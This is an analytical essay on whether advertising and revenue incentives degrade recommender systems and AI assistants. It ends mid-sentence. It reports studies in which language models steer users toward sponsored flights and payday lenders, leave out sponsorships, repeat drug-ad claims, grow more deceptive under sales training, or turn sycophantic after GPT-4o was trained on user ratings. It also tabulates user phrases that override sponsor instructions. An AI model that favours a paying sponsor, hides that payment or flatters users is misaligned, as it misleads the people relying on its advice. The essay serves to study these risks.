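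The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.04 for the median user with ads. The 91-cent difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25 for users with ads. A company could cite this result as proof if it had promised that ads would lower the median by no more than 10 percent, but not if it had promised a limit of 5 percent. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

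Users who were shown ads also spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the ads may have drawn people to other sites, in which case spending less time on Facebook did not necessarily make them worse off.

In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) interpret the same ad-free group differently. They estimate that ads reduce daily use by 2.0 minutes on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. In a separate experiment, they paid people to spend less time on each platform, and from the results they calculated what payment would reduce use as much as the ads do. On this basis, ads cost the average user the equivalent of $0.70 a day on Facebook and $0.20 on Instagram.

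Seventy cents a day is about $21 a month, seven times the largest loss in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' confidence interval. Part of the gap exists because one figure is a median and the other is an average, which a few heavy users can raise a great deal. The estimates are closer as a share of the platform's value to users, at 17 percent against less than 10. The rest of the gap depends on how lost time is interpreted. Goodman and colleagues treat less time on Facebook as a sign that ads make it less pleasant, but a user who left to buy a good pair of shoes would count that time as a benefit. Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in an antitrust case, though the company did not fund the paper.

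*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment that did not rely on Meta's data. 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension on their computers. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most ads for one group and, for another group, replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each group had its own control group.

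People who had 82 percent of their ads hidden spent about 6 percent more time on Facebook, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Showing people the wrong ads had no clear effect on their time on Facebook in the first six weeks, but reduced it by 13 percent over 19 weeks. This suggests that people get something from well-chosen ads and are slow to notice when they're gone. Neither change affected how much money people wanted in exchange for giving up Facebook for four weeks, but the researchers asked about this at the end of the sixth week, before the drop in time had appeared.

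All these Facebook studies change the ads and leave the rest of the feed alone, so they can't measure any harm that advertising does by shaping what Facebook shows between the ads. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) addresses this concern by examining whether dependence on advertising pushes platforms toward harmful content that holds people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore limit their favorable conclusion about advertising to a platform whose content stays the same.

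### What people say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the feed of Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's usual feed, which ranks by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

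People rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall than the newest-first feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than the newest-first feed's (by 0.18). The engagement feed's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Twitter's A/B tests had shown that the engagement feed makes people spend more time on the site. So time spent and stated preferences agreed weakly on average but disagreed about political tweets, and a deployer that looked only at average ratings would have missed the disagreement.

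Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each reader had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. Ratings measure what people want to see, and whether that is good for them depends on the standard of welfare the deployer chose.

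The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated one snapshot of their feeds. The researchers also left out advertisements, so the audit examines engagement as a proxy for revenue, not the direct effect of revenue.

Northwestern University (2026) reports on a newer, longer experiment with three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one that showed the newest posts first, and one that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and promoted constructive dialogue. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. A company could therefore make this change while preserving enjoyment, but a requirement that only set a minimum level of enjoyment would give it no reason to do so.

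### A recommender trained on questionnaires

If clicks and viewing time are poor proxies, a deployer can ask users directly and train on their answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Kuaishou uses for short videos. Users see a small box under the video with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The box appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video.

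Answers are extremely scarce. The box appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of the people who see it respond. A hundred million views therefore produce fewer than 10,000 answers, which ordinary training would drown in data on clicks and viewing time. Li and colleagues give the questionnaire its own small set of parameters, which data from clicks and viewing can't overwrite. These parameters feed into the main model, and an additional training term pushes that model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they did not. The overall training loss is

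behavior loss + λ₁ × questionnaire loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. Predicting behavior remains part of the objective, so the questionnaire supplements engagement without replacing it.

In a seven-day A/B test on two parts of the service, the new system raised engagement and satisfaction together:

| Change against the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
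| Time watching videos | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Questionnaire satisfaction | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Questionnaire dissatisfaction | −0.65% | −1.13% |

The result shows that a company doesn't always have to give up engagement to satisfy users by this measure. Some agreement between satisfaction and engagement was to be expected, though, because Li and colleagues had validated the questionnaire partly by showing that satisfied viewers engage more than usual. Seven days is also short compared with the year Pandora's listeners took to adjust. The question concerns a single video at the moment of viewing, and someone could be satisfied with each of a hundred videos but still regret spending the evening on them. The experiment also didn't test satisfaction against advertising revenue, the tradeoff a welfare floor would have to control.

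### What each proxy catches and misses

| Proxy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ads | Distrust that people learn from poor ads | Regret after a purchase, and better options that nobody showed |
| Time spent | Annoyance strong enough to keep people away | Whether the time was worth spending, or whether people left for something useful |
| Retention and subscriptions | Dissatisfaction that builds up over a year or more | Users with no good alternative, and people who subscribe to escape a worse free version |
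| Survey answers | Content that people watch or read but don't want | Harm the respondent doesn't know about, and the views of people who don't answer |
| Money wanted for giving up the service | The combined value of everything on it, including useful ads | Losses that are small beside the value of the whole service |

A deployer should combine several proxies, because some of their errors differ. A survey showed that the Twitter users disliked political tweets, which time spent would not have revealed. But combining proxies does not remove an error they share, and all five depend on users knowing how well the service treats them.

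Suppose a travel assistant recommends Hotel Birch and never mentions the quieter Hotel Alder. The traveler clicks, books, sleeps well enough and gives the assistant four stars. They come back the next month and would want just as much money to give the assistant up. By every proxy in the table, the recommendation succeeded. Even if the traveler felt the loss, it could be too small to detect. If poor recommendations cost each user $2 a month, a survey as large and precise as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' would probably miss it, because that study could reliably detect only differences of about $3.18 or more.

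### Do satisfied users already protect themselves?

On one reading of this evidence, long-run revenue already keeps the deployer's interests close to its users'. The strongest support comes from Google, which found that poor ads reduced later clicks and then halved its mobile ad load. Kuaishou's results fit this reading too, as does the drop in time spent by Facebook users who saw badly targeted ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a search-engine experiment in which users who saw more ads were more satisfied than those who saw fewer. If this reading is right, users need little further protection from a deployer that measures results over a year or more.

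The other reading is that users who can't notice harm, or can't leave, give the deployer no signal. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, call engagement and revenue "often conflicting objectives". Goodman and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in Facebook's ad load would reduce time spent by only about 0.9 percent. They attribute the company's restraint partly to conditions in the advertising market and to network effects, because each departing user makes the platform less useful to others. On that account, much of what protects users has little to do with their own dissatisfaction.

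Facebook also appears to show more ads to users who mind them least. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, ads made up about 13 percent of the average participant's feed, but the share was nearly 2 percentage points lower for users whose predicted response to ads was above the median. An economist would call this price discrimination, and it need not harm anyone, but people who don't react to ads, for whatever reason, get less protection than people who do.

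The clearest evidence about users who can't leave comes from the American antitrust case against Google, in which the court found that Google had monopoly power in general search. The court cited an internal study which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. This is compatible with the experiments on ads blindness, because users can ignore Google's ads and still use its search results, but to punish Google for poor results they have to find another search engine.

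The evidence favors the first reading for annoyances that users can see. Users respond to heavy or irrelevant advertising, and the measured harm is modest, but their response is slow and often too weak to stop a company from adding more. The experiments offer almost no evidence either way about harm that users can't see. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small difference in valuations, which could mean that ads do little harm or that people can't perceive the harm they do. None of these experiments measured the quality of recommendations that secretly depended on who paid.

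### An experiment that could decide

To separate the two readings, a deployer would have to measure the quality of its recommendations without relying on users' opinions. It could train two versions of a travel assistant that differ only in the revenue term and give each to a random group of users for at least 15 months, about as long as Pandora's listeners took to adjust. For a sample of requests, independent auditors who don't know which version they are judging would compare each recommended hotel with the best one available on measured noise, total price and distance. If audited quality had a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 3,500 recommendations per version would usually be enough to detect a loss of 0.02.

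The deployer would also vary what users know and how easily they can leave. A random half of each group would receive a monthly note listing any better hotels the assistant had passed over. A separately chosen random half would receive help moving their history and preferences to a competitor. Detecting a fall in yearly retention from 90 to 89.5 percent would take about 56,000 users in each group, which is feasible for a large platform.

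If the auditors found no difference between the versions, the revenue term would be harmless in that market by their standard. If the commercial version gave worse advice and users left it without any note or help, the first reading would hold, and the company would be losing customers through its own bias. If only users who received notes left, the harm would have been invisible to the others. If the notes made a difference only to users who also had help switching, the obstacle would be the difficulty of switching.

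Users might also stay when they have both the note and the help. They may think the loss is too small to matter, or the auditors may have measured something travelers don't value. Interviews with users who read the notes could show which explanation is right, and the deployer would then have to revise its standard of welfare before using it to set any floor.

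## Do language models keep serving the user when a sponsor pays?

A company has usually trained its assistant to give helpful and honest answers before it adds a revenue term to the training objective. If the assistant keeps giving such answers under commercial pressure, a small weight on revenue may do little harm, even where nobody can measure user welfare well. If commercial pressure easily overrides the earlier training, the company needs another way to protect users.

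Researchers have applied commercial pressure to language models in two ways. Some trained models on what sells, which changes the models' parameters. Others put an instruction or an advertisement into the context, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from the second method, although the dispute over revenue terms is about training.

### Training on simulated buyers' choices

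In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. They prompted the models to stay true to the product description. For each product, a model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated shoppers each chose the pitch they would buy from. GPT-4o mini played the shoppers, using a short biography for each.

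El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the pitches that most shoppers preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the shoppers wrote about each pitch. They then used GPT-4o to check pitches for 1,024 new products and flag those that seemed unfair or deceptive.

| Model and training method | Wins against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
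|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama trained in different ways. The sales figure comes from the version trained with rejection fine-tuning, which won 56.3 percent of head-to-head comparisons, 6.3 points more than an even split. Its misrepresentation rate rose by only 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent figure comes from the version trained with text feedback, which misrepresented the product in 2.60 percent of pitches, up from 2.28 percent, or about three more in every thousand.

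Even that small rise is uncertain. GPT-4o ran the check three times, and the percentages correspond to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 after it. The entire increase comes from one run. Reliably detecting a change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent would take about 36,000 pitches per model, whereas 1,000 are enough to detect a doubling.

After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rate was 57 percent higher, but its sales barely increased. This doesn't fit the idea that a model gains sales by becoming less honest. Either the training made the model less careful without any commercial benefit, or the difference of about five pitches in 1,024 is noise.

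The clearest harm appeared when El and Zou trained the same models to write popular social-media posts about news articles. They checked the posts for disinformation by looking for figures that were not in the article. After training with text feedback, Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, with little variation between runs, and its posts won 57.5 percent of comparisons. In one example, the model changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80. But Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent under the same method, even though its posts also became more popular.

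El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. In these runs, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent with text feedback, a larger increase than the one in the abstract. But averaged over both models and methods, disinformation in election speeches did not change, and posts encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly less common. Training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

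The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. In a survey, 38 valid participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. But the participants never received the products, whereas real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou note that feedback from people who can recognize and punish false claims might reduce the problem.

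Two features of El and Zou's experiment limit what we can conclude from it about assistants. The model's task was to sell, so it served the seller's interest from the start, whereas a travel assistant is supposed to advise the buyer. El and Zou also had no comparison model given the same amount of training on a noncommercial goal, such as accuracy, so some of the changes might come from further fine-tuning of any kind.

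### Ad writing at Meta

Meta used a similar method on a live service when it trained AdLlama, its ad-writing model, on click-through rates. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* reports a ten-week experiment with nearly 35,000 advertisers. Those with AdLlama got a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate on their ads than those with the imitation-only version. They also created more ad variations, which the paper interprets as a sign that they liked the model's suggestions.

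Those are measures of success for advertisers. The experiment did not test whether the new text changed the ads' accuracy or whether the people who clicked were glad they had. A clearer description of a useful product would raise the click rate, and so would an exaggerated one. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run, so they could reject false claims before users saw them, a check that is missing when an assistant answers users directly.

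*LLM-Auction* comes closer to an assistant with a revenue term, but it didn't measure whether the answers remained honest either.

### A soft instruction to favor sponsors

There is much more evidence on instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, prioritizing certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable, much cheaper one.

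Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70 percent, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 percent. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before answering, it never recommended the sponsored flight to users with well-paid occupations.

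Models inferred users' wealth from details such as occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of richer users and 48.6 percent of poorer ones. Reasoning widened this gap, raising the rate for richer users by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poorer users by 9, although the decrease was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that the models weighed the harm to users against the sponsor's gain. An extra $700 is a much smaller sacrifice for someone with $200,000 than for someone with $5,000, so a system that did this would steer the richer person toward the expensive flight more often. That person would still be $700 worse off for no benefit. A company could hardly call this neutral, and a model that infers wealth from a job title will sometimes be wrong.

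The models responded less consistently to the size of the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 1,200 trials. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 5 percentage points at any level of user wealth, and not always upward. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 points. The model behaved as if it had been told in general terms to promote sponsored options to users who seemed able to afford them, with little regard for the size of the commission.

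Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the requested one, but it left out the sponsorship in at least 95 percent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

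The most serious failure involved a user in financial distress. In Wu and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.1 was told to promote payday lenders and recommended one 71 percent of the time. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, two older OpenAI models were counted as doing so in all 200 trials, and ten open models in 958 of 1,000. The replication counted any reply that named one of the lenders or mentioned a payday loan, including warnings against them. Maier and colleagues estimate from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to establish a figure that low. The rate would still be very high even if the error were much larger.

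The exact rates for flights are less reliable than the overall pattern. Both studies used another language model to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the judge. Their first replication, built from the published description alone, gave 4.7 percent because a length limit left the judge's verdicts blank. With the judge Wu and colleagues used, the ten open models ranged from 17 to 81 percent, and all ten favored sponsors more often when the user was richer.

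### What users can change by asking

The pressure in these experiments comes from a few sentences in the system prompt, so adding another instruction can partly counteract it. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to serve only the customer, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often. Many still recommended it some of the time, though, and the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were often above 90 percent.

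Maier and colleagues changed the user's message but not the system prompt. Their most effective addition, at most 30 tokens long, asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

| Addition to the user's message | Sponsored choices, ten open models | Sponsored choices, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
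| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The experiment shows that users could easily override the bias by saying exactly what they wanted. For GPT-4o, the table request reduced sponsored choices from 45 percent to zero, while the deployer's own instruction to serve only the customer reduced them to 26 percent. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that asking for a table is enough, because the request also told the assistant how to choose. That rule alone produced most of the effect, and nobody tested a table without it.

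Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make such requests is the strongest remedy they measured. They also expect price-comparison services to limit how much sponsors can overcharge. Both remedies suit flights, where price is easy to compare and the model is given every option. They are weaker for someone who wants a quiet hotel. If the deployer's search passes only partner hotels to the assistant, even a neutral table will leave out Hotel Alder. If the assistant relies on the sponsors' own descriptions, the table's noise column will be wrong.

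A borrower in financial distress is less likely to shop around. Maier and colleagues didn't test their requests on the payday-loan case, but they argue that neither better-informed users nor comparison services would solve it, and that developers must train models to refuse such promotions.

### A labeled drug advertisement

Sponsor text can change a model's answer even without an instruction to favor the sponsor. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes an experiment that Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues published in The Lancet Digital Health as *Ad-verse Effects*. They gave 33 physician-written clinical cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some prompts contained only the case, while others began with a real drug ad clearly labeled as advertising.

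Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the ad and 47.6 percent with it. In four combinations of model and case, the ad raised the rate from zero to 100 percent. The large number of responses makes the average precise for the cases tested, but there were only 33 cases, so the effect could be quite different elsewhere in medicine.

The effect also varied by company among the model versions available in February 2026. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French article on the study, it exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect, so putting ads in a model's context does not inevitably produce one.

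The ads mostly shifted the choice between medically appropriate treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. If the appropriate treatments were equally good for the patient, the models could meet a welfare floor, or even a baseline guarantee with a margin of zero, but they would still violate payment independence. The researchers did not examine costs, so recommending an equally effective but more expensive drug could have left patients worse off without affecting the results.

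Although the ad was labeled for the model, a patient who saw only the answer would often have had no reason to suspect that the model had seen an ad. In a subset of written answers, models mentioned the ad only 29.9 percent of the time. When they chose the advertised drug, they repeated about half of the ad's claims, compared with a fifth in their other answers.

This result supports keeping ads out of the answering model's context, as OpenAI says it does by default. It also suggests a risk when a user shares an ad with an assistant to ask about it. But the experiment placed a single ad directly before a single question and didn't test any company's ad system.

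### Following orders and learning a preference

The flight results may not predict what a revenue term would do in training, because the sponsor's interest entered through the system prompt. A system prompt is the deployer's legitimate way of giving a model instructions, and developers train models to follow it. A model that recommends the sponsored flight may therefore be putting the deployer's instruction ahead of the user's interest without having acquired any lasting preference for sponsors. The deployer can remove the pressure by deleting the sentence about partner airlines, whereas removing a preference from the model's parameters would take further training.

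Training a model could do more harm than instructing it, because training can teach it which details bring in money. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly reacted to the commission rate that Maier and colleagues showed it, whereas the model in *LLM-Auction* learned to favor high bids. A trained model might also learn subtler methods than recommending an expensive flight, such as describing the noisier hotel as "lively". A user who asks for a neutral table might then get a biased one.

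On the other hand, the prompt experiments could exaggerate the harm. Their prompts instruct the model to favor sponsors and usually offer no reward for serving the user, while a real training objective would include both. A developer would also notice and penalize an assistant that sent desperate people to payday lenders, if only to avoid a scandal. And training on user ratings may strengthen a model's resistance to sponsors even when the reward includes some revenue.

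Prompt experiments also can't show whether training with a commercial reward changes behavior outside the training situations. El and Zou cite Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples can become harmful or deceptive in unrelated tasks. A reward for hotel commissions is much milder than training on unsafe examples, and El and Zou tested their models only on the tasks they had trained them for. It is still unknown whether an assistant trained to sell hotels would give worse medical advice.

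A deployer can't count on ordinary quality tests to reveal the problem. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to include ads lowered their scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2 percent. A model can answer exam questions almost as well as before and still give different advice about what to buy.

### The missing experiment

To find out what a revenue term does, researchers would need to train the same model with and without it, then add each proposed protection in turn. They could use a travel assistant and a few hundred hotels that auditors have already scored for noise, price and distance. They would measure user welfare by the recommended hotel's audited scores, weighted by what the traveler asked for. They would keep those scores out of training and use ratings from people who see only the assistant's answer. As in real life, the model would not be penalized for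 omissions those people can't notice.

| Version | What training rewards | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | User ratings | Training separation |
| Unprotected | User ratings plus commissions | None |
| Small weight | User ratings plus a tenth as much for commissions, with a KL penalty | Weighing revenue against user value |
| Floor | Commissions, while ratings stay above a set level for each group of travelers | Floor under user welfare |
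| Independence | User ratings plus commissions, with a penalty if answers change when payments do | Payment independence |

The researchers would choose half the hotels by lottery to pay a commission, so that sponsors are no better than other hotels on average. After training, they would hold a new lottery. If the assistant switches to favoring the new sponsors, it is responding to the current payments. If it keeps favoring the old ones, it has learned to favor those hotels by name, and the independence version's penalty might not remove that bias.

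Every version would need to start with two models, one that has already had general training in helpfulness and honesty and an otherwise similar one that has not. If the revenue term does less damage to the first, that training helps the model resist the revenue term's effects. El and Zou's experiment can't test this because both of their models had already had such training.

Each finished model would then answer the same requests in four contexts: one with no sponsor text, one listing the commissions, one with a soft instruction like Wu and colleagues', and one with a labeled ad. This would show whether commercial training makes a model more susceptible to sponsor text, and whether the twin, which was never trained on revenue, favors the sponsor as soon as an ad appears in its context. Some requests would ask for a neutral table, to test whether that remedy still works when the bias is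 in the parameters.

The researchers would have to repeat the training as well as the test. Suppose average welfare varies by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With one run per version, a real loss of 0.02 would be only 1.4 times the standard error, too little to rule out chance. With five runs per version, it would be about 3.2 times the standard error. Training five versions from each of two starting points, five times each, would take 50 runs. El and Zou needed one or two hours on a single graphics processor for each run, and about 75 hours for the whole project. Reinforcement learning would take longer, but a university laboratory could still afford it.

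If the unprotected version serves travelers as well as the twin does, the researchers would first need to check whether it earned more in commissions. If it didn't, the training may have failed to teach it to sell, as with Qwen's sales pitches, and the result would not be evidence of resistance. If it did earn more and the audited scores showed no loss to travelers, defenders of a small revenue weight would have the direct evidence they now lack.

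If travelers did lose, the protections should have different effects. Where user welfare is nearly flat around its peak, the version with a tenth of the weight should do about a hundredth of the harm. The floor version should keep average ratings above the limit, but the audited scores might still fall, especially for light sleepers. The independence version should be unaffected by the new lottery, though it might still recommend poor hotels. The KL penalty is worth testing separately at several strengths, because El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which such a penalty reduced the harmful side effects of fine-tuning but also made the model perform worse.

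Results from a small model might not apply to the assistants people use. In Wu and colleagues' tests, larger models treated users better in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Deployers would therefore have to repeat the experiment on their own models, with their own training data and commissions.

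## Does the revenue interest return by other routes, and can outsiders tell?

A company that keeps commissions and advertising income out of the rewards its models learn from still needs revenue. Its managers still decide which model to launch, which ads to accept and how much to spend on protecting users. Each of these decisions can bring the revenue interest back, and people outside the company see only the result.

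### Launching the version that earns most

Suppose engineers train ten versions of a travel assistant on user ratings alone. Each version recommends either Hotel Alder, which is quieter, or Hotel Birch, which is noisier but pays $21 per booking. Every user books the recommended hotel. By chance, the versions recommend Birch 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 25 percent of the time. In an A/B test, the ten versions earn an average of $420 per 100 users. The version that recommends Birch most often earns $525, so managers launch it.

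The harm is small at first. On the raters' scale, where Alder is worth 0.8 and Birch 0.6, the launched version gives an average welfare of 0.75 instead of 0.76. But the engineers build the next ten versions from the winner, and if these vary as much as before, the new winner recommends Birch 30 percent of the time. After ten such launches, Birch's share is 70 percent, welfare is 0.66 and income is 3.5 times its original level. In the earlier example, an explicit commission term raised Birch's share to almost the same level, 69 percent.

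The company would also detect the gain much more easily than the harm. About 1,100 users per version are usually enough to detect that Birch's share has risen from 20 to 25 percent. Detecting the matching loss of 0.01 in welfare takes about 14,000 users per version if ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. After a test with 5,000 users per version, a manager may truthfully report higher income and no significant change in satisfaction.

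Selection is weaker than training, though. The best of ten random versions is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 only about 2.5. Selection is also harmless if the versions that earn more serve users just as well. The drift in the example happens because income and user welfare conflict and each round starts from the previous winner.

A company could prevent this by hiding income from the people who choose between versions and having them pick the one with the best user ratings. They would also have to ignore measures that rise with income, such as completed bookings. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well would expose the gradual loss.

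### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a launch decision that went wrong. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

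Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests tracked flattery specifically. The standard evaluations generally looked good and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It was therefore using thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether the training had worked. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in the tests too.

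OpenAI's account doesn't attribute the decision to revenue, and ChatGPT had no ads at the time. The case is evidence about selection by user approval, so it is also relevant to companies that keep revenue out of training but still launch whatever users like best. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. That gives its staff a reason to act on concerns they can't yet measure, although they still have to decide which concerns are serious enough to block a launch.

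### Meta's limit on lost revenue

A revenue interest can also limit the work of the people who protect users. In a November 2025 Reuters article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Jeff Horwitz described internal Meta documents. According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote.

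YouTube's guardrails, described earlier, hold other metrics steady when engineers change the ranking, whereas Meta's reported guardrail limited how much income its safety team's actions could cost the company. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk. If Meta lost all the income from each ad it removed, the team could have removed ads worth only about 4 percent of that amount before reaching the limit. Meta would lose less if honest advertisers bought the vacated space, but the limit also had to cover income lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake.

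Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Meta had also begun to charge suspected scammers more in its ad auctions. According to Stone, this reduced scam reports in tests and slightly reduced advertising revenue, so Meta accepted some loss of income.

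A second Reuters article, from December 2025, reported that a dedicated team at Meta had cut scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 percent of the company's Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta disbanded the team after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his views on the work, and the share rose back to about 16 percent by mid-2025. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

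These documents concern the policing of ads. A company could train a fraud detector only on confirmed scams, with no revenue term, and then set it to block so few advertisers that income barely changes. Someone inspecting the detector's training would find nothing wrong. The same thing could happen with an assistant.

### Irrelevant ads in Amazon search

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon knowingly made its search results worse. According to Marketing Dive, Amazon's staff called irrelevant ads "defects". Vice quotes examples from the FTC's complaint, including an ad for a Lakers T-shirt in a search for a Seahawks one, and an ad for buck urine in a search for water bottles.

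The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told executives to "accept more defects". It also alleges that advertising brought in more than Amazon lost "by degrading consumers' shopping experience" (Fortune, 2023). If true, this is direct evidence against the idea that a company's interest in long-run revenue protects its users, because Amazon would have noticed that shoppers disliked the ads, counted the lost sales, and still found the ads worth it.

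Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had confused normal retail practices with anticompetitive ones (RTTNews). In 2024 the judge let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). The allegations remain unproven. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reported on 30 November that a trial before the judge alone was due to start on 29 March 2027. The two sides had earlier disputed that date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. Much of the recent argument concerns Amazon's pricing rules, so the trial may not settle what happened with the ads.

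### Swapping the sponsor

Outsiders can test an assistant without knowing how its developers trained it. In a paired test, an auditor asks the same questions twice and changes only who pays.

The number of answers depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the share of answers that recommend Birch when it doesn't pay, and p₂ the share when it does. Auditors commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when payment has no effect, and want 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. Each of the two sets of answers, or arms, then needs about

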